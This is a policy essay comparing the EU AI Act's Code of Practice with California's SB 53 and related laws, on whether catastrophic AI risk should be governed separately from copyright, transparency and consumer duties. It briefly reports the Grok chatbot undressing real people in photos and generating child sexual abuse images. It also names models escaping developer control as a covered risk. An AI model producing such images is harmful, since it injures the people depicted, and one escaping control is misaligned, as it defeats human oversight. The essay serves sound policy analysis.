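# Should catastrophic AI risk be managed together with copyright, transparency and consumer obligations, or separately?

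## What can be combined and what can be separated

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and governments have imposed several kinds of duties on this work. Some concern catastrophic risk, the chance that a single event causes mass death or billions of dollars in damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. Others concern copyright in training material, public disclosure about the models, and consumer protection. Lawmakers and companies increasingly handle catastrophic risk as a separate compliance stream, with its own rules, documents, staff and reports. Supporters expect this to protect attention to rare and terrible events, while critics expect it to leave gaps between the streams. Direct evidence from AI companies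 is thin, so much of the argument relies on evidence from older industries, including banking and oil refining.

### One release and its paperwork

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm, which is broader than catastrophic risk. American state bills set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European definition also includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

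The company can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as "separately authored". A company that signs the safety chapter keeps a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Before the release it also sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it is going ahead.

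California handles catastrophic AI risk, training-data transparency and consumer protection in separate laws. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the law's duties as including a published framework, public transparency reports and regular summaries of internal catastrophic-risk assessments. AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets. The state's consumer law bars misleading claims about the product.

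So the company has about nine documents to write or update, five in Europe and four in California. Five of the nine deal mainly with catastrophic or systemic risk. The company could reduce the number slightly by writing one framework for both places.

### One inventory of training data, used three times

Several of those documents draw on the same facts. The company could keep a single inventory of the model's training data, with a row for each dataset listing its source, size, collection dates, license and any filtering.

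The copyright staff need the inventory's source and license columns. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, often through a file on a website that lists what crawlers should not access. Staff can use the inventory to check which sites opted out and whether the crawlers complied.

The staff who write the public summary need much the same information as the staff who check copyright. Under the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company names its large public datasets, describes its crawlers and the period of collection, and lists the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content it scraped. It also describes how it respected opt-outs, so the summary can use the results of the copyright check.

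Biosecurity staff can search the same training data for material that would help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, and remove it before training. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, liken this to inherently safe design in engineering, because it changes the product itself instead of adding a guard that could later fail. They report mixed evidence on filtering. It may keep models robustly ignorant in complex fields such as science and engineering, but it does less against simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and filters are costly and make mistakes. The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists data filtering as an example of a safety measure, and its Model Report contains a high-level description of the training data.

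A shared inventory of training data is about as good a case for combining the work as the subject offers, but it has a limit. Suppose a virology publisher licenses its whole archive to the company. The copyright staff approve that row of the inventory because a contract covers the data. For licensed data, the public template requires little more than a yes and a tick for text or images. The template's entry on removed content concerns illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content, and journal articles are legal. The row therefore meets the copyright and transparency requirements, yet it may be the most dangerous row in the inventory. Nobody will find that out until someone who knows virology checks it for catastrophic risk.

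### Four levels

A law, a company's paperwork, its staff, and its release decisions can each handle catastrophic AI risk together with copyright, transparency and consumer obligations, or separately. In a release decision, named people approve or refuse the use or sale of a model.

| Level | Separate | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Catastrophic risk has its own statute, chapter or regulator | One law and one regulator cover all the duties |
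| Documents | The safety framework and safety reports stand apart from the copyright policy and training summary | One policy and one report cover each model |
| Teams and officers | A safety team and its head answer for catastrophic risk only | One risk or compliance office answers for everything |
| Release decision | Approval on catastrophic risk stands alone and can stop a release | One person or committee weighs all the duties and gives one answer |

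A company can combine some parts of this work and separate others. It might give all three chapters of the EU Code to one compliance department, with one inventory and one calendar of deadlines, and still let the head of safety veto releases. Another company might have separate teams and reports but have its chief executive make all the decisions in one meeting.

"One decision" in the bottom row covers two arrangements. In the milder one, the same people consider copyright and catastrophic risk in one meeting, and a failure on either stops the release, so deciding together doesn't require trading one risk against another. In the other, they weigh the total risk. Established risk management has a principle for this, which Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction somewhere else. Applied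 across streams, that would let excellent copyright compliance make up for a weaker defense against biological misuse. The EU Code rules this out for its signatories, who promise to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.

### Three meanings of "integration"

The word "integration" is ambiguous. In the debate over how to organize compliance, it means managing catastrophic risk together with copyright, transparency and consumer obligations. People inside AI companies more often use it to mean moving safety staff into the groups that train models or build products. It can also mean making one team responsible for the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

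Evidence about one of these changes is of little use for judging the others. A company that dissolves a central safety team and spreads its members among product groups has integrated its safety staff, but it may not have changed how it handles catastrophic risk in relation to copyright. Likewise, a company can have a single team for all catastrophic dangers and keep it completely separate from the lawyers.

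### Enterprise risk management and the three lines model

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a company's risks in one process, with one report to the board and one register that lists each risk's likelihood, impact and owner. Companies commonly follow the international standard ISO 31000, in which they set criteria, identify and analyze their risks, compare the results with the criteria and reduce any risk that is too high. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities, while safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 start with harm to people. The difference hardly matters for a copyright claim, but it matters a great deal for an engineered pandemic, because the rest of the world could lose far more than the company has. A register that records only the company's own losses will therefore understate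 the danger.

The three lines model, which Schuett (2022) adapts to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, divides risk management among three groups. The first line is the managers who run research and products, and they own the risks they create. The second is a risk and compliance function that advises, monitors and challenges those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board independently of management. A company can use the model for catastrophic risk alone or for all its risks, so adopting it does not settle whether to manage them separately. Critics, Schuett reports, complain that the second line is often too close to the people seeking profit and adopts their appetite for risk, which is a reason for caution about placing safety staff in product groups. Although the model is popular, Schuett found no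 good study showing that it reduces risk.

### The claims for separation

The main argument for separation is that frequent, measurable duties can crowd out attention to rare, severe risks when both share the same staff and agenda. A copyright complaint comes from someone who expects a reply, and a late training summary can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Nothing similar prompts work on catastrophic risk. Schuett notes that risk departments typically track numbers such as incidents and the share of staff trained, but a count of catastrophes would be zero whether a year was well run or merely lucky. If the same people are responsible for both, the argument goes, work with deadlines will fill the agenda. This argument applies only when staff or agendas are shared, so it gives little reason to oppose a single inventory of data.

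Another claim is that catastrophic risk calls for a different kind of judgment from copyright. Compliance with a copyright opt-out depends on whether a crawler obeyed it, while managing catastrophic risk requires a risk tolerance, which is a limit on risk set by a company or by law, and a safety margin below that limit. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the American aviation standard, under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies have no limit this exact and mostly use capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger extra protection. The EU Code adds a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may miss some of its abilities, and users may defeat the safeguards.

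Multiplying likelihood by impact, a common way to score risks, can rank a lawsuit above a catastrophe. In an invented example, a copyright suit has a 50 percent chance of costing a billion dollars, and a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of doing 100 billion dollars of damage. The lawsuit scores 500 million dollars and the catastrophe 100 million, so the lawsuit goes to the top of the risk register. A company that sets a limit on catastrophic risk in advance could still find that 0.1 percent chance unacceptable, whatever else is on the register.

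The contrast is less sharp than its supporters suggest. Courts can take years to decide whether a use of copyrighted work was lawful, and many legal duties depend on what is proportionate. A separate stream does not guarantee the margins either, since Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' safety frameworks, which are already separate documents, often leave them out.

The third claim, a political one, is that people who reject copyright rules may still accept safety rules. The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed the safety chapter of the EU Code but not the other two. In a statement reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It later sued to block California's AB 2013. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction, and *xAI v. Bonta*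 (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes an appeal. Meta refused the whole Code, so a separate safety chapter did not win over every objector. Signing is also only a commitment, and companies that make the most advanced models have the Act's safety duties whether or not they sign. xAI's choice therefore probably changed how it proves compliance more than what it must do.

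### The claims for combination

Schuett describes how a risk can go unmanaged because no team is responsible for it, or because two teams each assume that the other is. This could happen with the licensed virology archive. If the biosecurity staff review only what the crawlers collected, and the contract staff consider only rights, the archive goes into training with two approvals but without anyone having asked about pathogens. Schuett thinks it plausible that such gaps lie behind some recorded AI incidents, but concedes that this is speculation because there is no public data. A combined office is one way to prevent such gaps, but requiring both teams to review every new dataset might work as well.

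Supporters of combination also argue that the streams share causes of failure as well as evidence. A company that cannot say where its data came from will fail to honour copyright opt-outs, publish a poor summary of the data and filter it badly. A hurried release can shorten both the legal review and the safety tests. On this view, a run of small compliance failures is a warning sign of catastrophic risk that a safety team will miss if it never sees the failures.

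Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risk among several executives, because that can dilute it, and suggests that large technology companies extend their existing risk teams instead of creating new ones for AI. He admits that those teams mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation, which is what supporters of separation fear. Directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. Internal audit could give them an independent account of the whole company, whereas *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes outside checks on frontier AI as largely confined to narrow technical domains, with little evidence that they extend to company-wide governance. A board may therefore know how a model scored on a biology test but not whether anyone would have stopped the release because of the score.

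The last argument for managing these obligations together is that it saves effort. Few people understand both AI and risk management, and separate streams can lead them to do the same work twice. Schuett himself gives this concern little weight for catastrophic risks, and thinks companies should err toward too much coverage. Separate documents also need not duplicate work, because under the EU Code a company can refer in its Model Report to information it has already given the AI Office elsewhere.

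## The EU Code of Practice and its three separate chapters

The Code's three chapters follow a division in the AI Act. Article 53 sets documentation, copyright and training-summary duties for every provider of general-purpose models, and requires providers to give information to companies that build products on their models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce that risk, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Every company with these additional duties also has those in Article 53.

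The computing power used in training usually determines how a model is classified. CSET (2025), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives the thresholds as 10^23 floating-point operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, for example because it has very many users. *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, describes an exemption from the documentation duties for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

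Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, in four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety rules on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Marta Ziosi, lead author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, was a vice-chair of the risk assessment group. The drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

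### What each chapter requires

Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard Model Documentation Form for each model. The entries include the license, technical specifications, uses and datasets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The company passes the relevant parts to businesses that build on the model, gives the AI Office the information it requests, and keeps the form current.

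Under the copyright chapter, a company takes five steps. It writes a copyright policy and names the people responsible for it, crawls only content it can lawfully access, obeys opt-outs, takes measures against outputs that infringe copyright, and provides a contact for complaints. The measures on outputs changed most during the drafting. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, objected that early proposals for AI systems would in practice have forced companies to filter outputs, restricting users' rights to some extent. The drafters dropped those proposals in the second draft. The safety chapter, by contrast, lists output filtering as an example of a good safeguard. The difference is sensible because a filter that blocks anything resembling a protected work can also block lawful quotation and parody.

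The safety chapter is by far the longest. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company writes its safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could come about.
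3. It studies each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined beforehand. The tiers rest on measurable capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead.
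6. It gives the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report.
7. After release it monitors the model, gives outside evaluators free access in most cases, and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The companies still choose their own tiers. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), accepts this as hard to avoid while the science is young. But he objects that the Code doesn't cover models a company uses only for its own research, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. He regards these internal models as a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

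### Where the chapters need the same information

The Model Documentation Form and the Model Report must both describe the model, its training data and its expected uses. The safety chapter also suggests reviewing the training data for signs of poisoning or tampering, and a shared inventory of the data could help with this. A company could sensibly have one team collect this information.

The transparency information, however, goes to businesses that build on the model, while the Model Report goes to the AI Office, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary of the Model Report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticizes this limit because it keeps outsiders from checking the company's work.

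Under the copyright chapter, companies should name a contact for complaints, and under the safety chapter they should make it easy for users and businesses to report serious incidents. Someone who finds a dangerous failure may write to the wrong address. A shared intake desk would solve this by sorting the messages, and different people could still judge copyright complaints and biological risks.

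### Commitment 8: who answers for systemic risk

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company into four roles, and the European Commission's text describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient for each.

| Role | Task | Who would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises the company's whole process for managing systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee |
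| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Conducts risk assessments, and helps and checks the owners | An executive who runs neither research nor products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

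This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. Companies can divide the work differently if that suits their structure, and small ones may give oversight to a single director. The board must also make sure the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Commitment 8 assigns roles and resources only for managing systemic risks from the company's models. The copyright chapter requires the company to name responsible people, but it has no independent monitor, report to the board or other comparable measures. The promise not to retaliate against staff who go to the authorities also covers only information about systemic risks, so an engineer who reports that the company ignored copyright opt-outs would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

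Commitment 8 does not stop the people responsible for catastrophic risk from handling copyright as well. One of its examples for the monitoring role is a chief risk officer, who would normally cover all of a company's risks, and another is a vice president for the safety framework, who would cover one. An audit committee also has other business. The model arrangement only rules out having the same person monitor the risk and run the research or products that create it. The Code is therefore close to neutral on whether catastrophic risk should have its own staff. It protects the monitors from commercial pressure, and its requirement for adequate resources gives them some protection from being crowded out by other work. But it sets no minimum budget or headcount, so much depends on what a board considers adequate.

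### Which risks belong in the safety chapter

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition also refers to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In the argument over the Code, the drafters relied on the reference to capabilities, while rights groups relied on the reference to effects.

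The list of compulsory risks narrowed during drafting. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reports that the first draft included large-scale disinformation. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatened rights or democratic values, and both included large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four risks compulsory: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It put discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on a list "for potential consideration".

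The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups protested in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025). They argued that companies could now pick which of these risks to investigate, that outside assessors would then look only at those, and that businesses building on the model might hear nothing about the others. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act sent their own protest, and one of them, Brando Benifei, told Meyer he thought there was pressure from the United States.

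Critics who called the list optional slightly overstated the change. Companies still had to add any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' notes referred to risks that providers "may choose to assess", so the critics had reason to read the list that way.

The drafters replied that some of the omitted risks were serious but that other rules dealt with them better, including other parts of the AI Act, the EU's privacy law, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms. The joint letter answered that the AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risks regardless of anyone else's duties, and that some of these dangers come from how a company trains its model. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of LAION-5B, a large public image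 dataset. Researchers could find child abuse material in it only because it was open, whereas often only the company that holds a closed dataset can inspect it.

Another argument for the third draft was that it stayed close to companies' existing safety frameworks. The CDT letter replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material, so following them would leave the same gap in the Code.

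The legal argument is harder to settle. The Act allows the Commission to designate a model because of its reach, and it would be odd to then ignore the risks that come from that reach. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue that if the Commission had designated R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that probably fell below the computing threshold, DeepSeek could have signed the Code and ignored most of the human-rights risks. But the words "specific to" must have some meaning, and a harm that any cheap model can cause is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced ones.

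The final text is a compromise:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | The same four |
| Child abuse material, intimate images, discrimination, privacy | Listed "for potential consideration" | Examples that companies must draw on when they list possible systemic risks |
| Test for adding a risk | Foreseeable, and specific to high-impact capabilities | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale |
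| Risk tiers | Compulsory for the four, optional for others | Compulsory for the four; other criteria allowed for the rest if tiers do not suit them |

A company must now consider the other risks and describe in its Model Report how it did so, but it can still exclude any that it decides are not specific to high-impact capabilities. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, both members of the European Parliament, welcomed the result as a "first level of protection". *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, was more critical, complaining that private-sector interests had come before civil society's requests.

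Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, reversed the usual crowding-out argument in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft. It predicted that heavy effort on the listed categories would leave too few resources for systemic risks with better recent evidence. Like the supporters of separation, it had no data from AI companies to support its prediction. Both arguments assume a fixed budget. If that assumption is right, a narrow safety chapter protects attention to its four risks only if another law covers the rest.

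### xAI signs one chapter

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI is the only company listed as signing only one chapter. It objected to the copyright provisions and said that the parts of the Act and the Code outside safety contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to Reuters. Meta, which signed none of the chapters, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act.

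The Commission answered that xAI must prove through "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Under guidance from the European Commission (2025), a company outside the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also face more requests for information and for access to the model. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

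The separate chapters seem to have won a safety commitment from xAI without giving companies an easy way out of the other chapters. Many AI companies are in copyright disputes and had a motive to avoid the copyright chapter, yet 21 signatories accepted all three chapters and only xAI did not. Given how strongly xAI objected to the copyright rules, it would quite possibly have followed Meta and refused a single, indivisible Code, although nobody can know that. The EU also appears to have given up little by letting xAI sign one chapter, because xAI's copyright duties stayed in force and its paperwork probably grew.

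The gain was also small, because Article 55 bound xAI anyway and a signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. But xAI's signature gave the AI Office a detailed text to hold the company to, with reporting deadlines, independent monitoring and a ban on releasing any model whose risks xAI finds unacceptable. So the separate chapters probably did a little good here.

### The Grok images

Within months, a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok showed what the signature covered. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could post a photo of a real person and have Grok undress them. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

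According to CREATe, a copyright research center at the University of Glasgow, X at first warned users that they would face consequences for illegal content. X then admitted lapses in its safeguards and, in mid-January, blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) cites reports that the feature remained available in other applications.

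The safety chapter mentioned this harm, but the transparency and copyright chapters did not cover it. A company can document a model perfectly and respect every copyright opt-out while the model generates images that undress children. *Grok Unleashed*, by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, argues that by signing the safety chapter xAI committed itself to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics attributes the passage to Appendix 1.4, which lists the four compulsory risks, but it is in Appendix 1.1, among the examples. This weakens the argument, because xAI had to put the risk on its initial list of risks but did not necessarily have to assess it fully or refuse to release the model because of it.

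xAI would have had a case for striking it off. Undressing someone in a photo does not take a frontier model, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had already written about "nudifying" applications in March 2025. In the final text, a model's reach counts only as a contributing feature of systemic risk, while a link to high-impact capabilities is essential. So the spread of the images through X, which made the scandal so large, would not by itself have made the risk systemic under the Code.

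The chapter's incident rules are broader. Signatories must report within 15 days when their model has led to serious harm to someone's mental health or to a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. On a plain reading, that includes many of the Grok images. The reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and companies file them only after the harm has happened.

The Commission responded under platform law, opening an investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, as Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Those articles require large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The DSA uses "systemic risk" for harms that spread through platforms, however capable the technology behind them is. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would not begin for another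 half a year.

Both sides of the drafting dispute can cite the xAI image scandal. The drafters had said that platform law was the better tool, and the Commission did use it. The critics had warned that somebody needed to examine the model before release, and if anyone at xAI did, that did not prevent the images. Vergnolle argues that the DSA's own risk rules should have helped to prevent the scandal. If that is right, the existing rules were not properly applied, and a longer list in the Code might not have changed much.

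The EU closed the remaining gap with a ban on "nudification" tools. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), lawmakers amended the AI Act to add the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, almost a year after the scandal. The ban applies regardless of a model's size or reach, or whether the company signed the Code, and a company cannot avoid it by judging the risk acceptable.

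The case is limited evidence about whether to separate catastrophic risk from other duties. The harm was grave, but it was not the kind of catastrophe that separate safety teams exist to prevent. Anyone at xAI could have foreseen it, without the two kinds of expertise that might be needed to spot the danger in a licensed virology archive. The case does show what can happen when a harm sits at the edge of a narrow safety chapter. A company can treat it as a matter for another law, and the authorities enforce that law only after the harm occurs.

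### The fines compared

A breach of Article 55 carries the same maximum fine as a late training summary, 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum for the Act's prohibited practices is 7 percent or 35 million euros, which presumably applies to the nudification ban too. The maximum under the DSA is 6 percent.

| Duty | Maximum fine | For a turnover of 10 billion euros |
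|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary (Article 53) | 3 percent or 15 million euros | 300 million |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk (Article 55) | 3 percent or 15 million euros | 300 million |
| Assessing and reducing risks on a large platform (DSA) | 6 percent | 600 million |
| Avoiding prohibited AI practices (AI Act) | 7 percent or 35 million euros | 700 million |

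In principle, a missing training summary could draw as large a fine as a failure to assess the risk of a biological attack. The Commission must consider the gravity of a breach, though, and it can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost far more than a fine. Even so, equal ceilings on fines do little to focus a company's attention on catastrophic risk. A missing summary is easier to detect than weak biology tests, which take access and expertise to judge, and rightsholders can sue for damages over copyright failures.

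The fines may be too low to deter anyone in either case. Papadatos noted in AI Frontiers in 2025 that many frontier companies spent far more than they earned. A penalty based on turnover is small next to such a company's budget for building models, so the company might choose to pay it rather than comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the rules against every model in use. No fine under Article 53 or Article 55 appears to have become public in the first four months.

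Whether the AI Office can police the safety chapter depends heavily on its staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter published a statement calling for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 on the AI Act as a whole. They admired the existing staff but saw them constantly working to urgent deadlines. As a result, they wrote, it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI and think about what they meant for the office. They asked the Commission to set up a separate foresight unit. Their account of the workload is an impression formed over nine months of working with the office, before its enforcement powers began, and they gave no figures to support it. It is still one of the few first-hand descriptions of crowding out in AI governance, and it concerns a regulator.

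## American catastrophic-risk laws beside copyright and consumer law

The EU's three chapters share one Act and one regulator, whereas California has given catastrophic risk its own statute, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, a bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, by Latham & Watkins's count, and several of them bind the same companies but do not concern catastrophic risk.

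### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds 500 million dollars (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

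- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count a fall in share prices as damage, and it does not cover information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

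This definition is narrower than the EU Code's list, which includes harmful manipulation. Other laws would have to cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time, because no single incident would reach the definition's threshold. They would probably also have to cover a billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals directed the model step by step, since humans would be supervising it.

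### What companies must publish and report

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft, and reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

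With each new frontier model, the company publishes a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The American law is broader on this point because the EU Code leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research.

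Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the public will get an anonymized annual summary.

A company can include its SB 53 transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that many developers publish with a model. SB 53 does not prohibit the company from putting its training-data summary there too, so one document could meet the requirements of separate statutes.

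However, the statute protects employees who report catastrophic dangers only if their jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A copyright lawyer who realized that a licensed virology archive was dangerous would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The neighboring laws

Each of the other California laws applies to a different group of companies:

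| Law | Main duty | Who it covers | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for the largest | 1 January 2026 |
| AB 2013 | Post a summary of training data | Developers of generative AI available to Californians, whatever their size | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 942 | Mark AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Providers of systems with more than a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
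| SB 243 | Make clear that a companion chatbot is AI, and keep a protocol for users who mention suicide | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 |

Of these laws, AB 2013 is the closest to copyright. Developers must state whether their datasets contain copyrighted works and whether they bought or licensed the data. The law covers systems released since 2022, and developers must post the documentation before each new release or substantial modification, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

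New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is placing a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Only SB 53 is in force until January.

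SB 53 is separate from California's consumer law, but the state's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and much of that law. Consumer issues could therefore crowd out catastrophic risk in the Attorney General's office as well as within companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An office that relies on tips will probably hear more often from consumers than from biosecurity specialists.

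### A separate law needs its own trigger

Copyright law applies to anyone who copies a protected book, and consumer law to anyone who misleads a customer, so neither needs a threshold for how powerful an AI model must be. A separate law on catastrophic risk needs one because it imposes duties before any harm has occurred, and lawmakers do not want every small company to have to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

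SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, which a company can estimate before training starts. The weakness of this measure is that better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. If a new technique made each operation three times as productive, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was just as dangerous.

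Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California's SB 53 counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the initial training run. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the company's figure includes them too, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Most of the year's Claude models are therefore apparently not "frontier models" under the law.

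For those models, the company has no SB 53 duty to publish a transparency report, send internal-use summaries or report incidents. Anthropic probably remains covered, because "most" allows for exceptions and one commenter in the same discussion guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations. One model above that threshold makes the company a frontier developer, and the whistleblower rules then apply to all its general-purpose models. But the statute would not cover a company whose models all stayed below the threshold, however capable they were.

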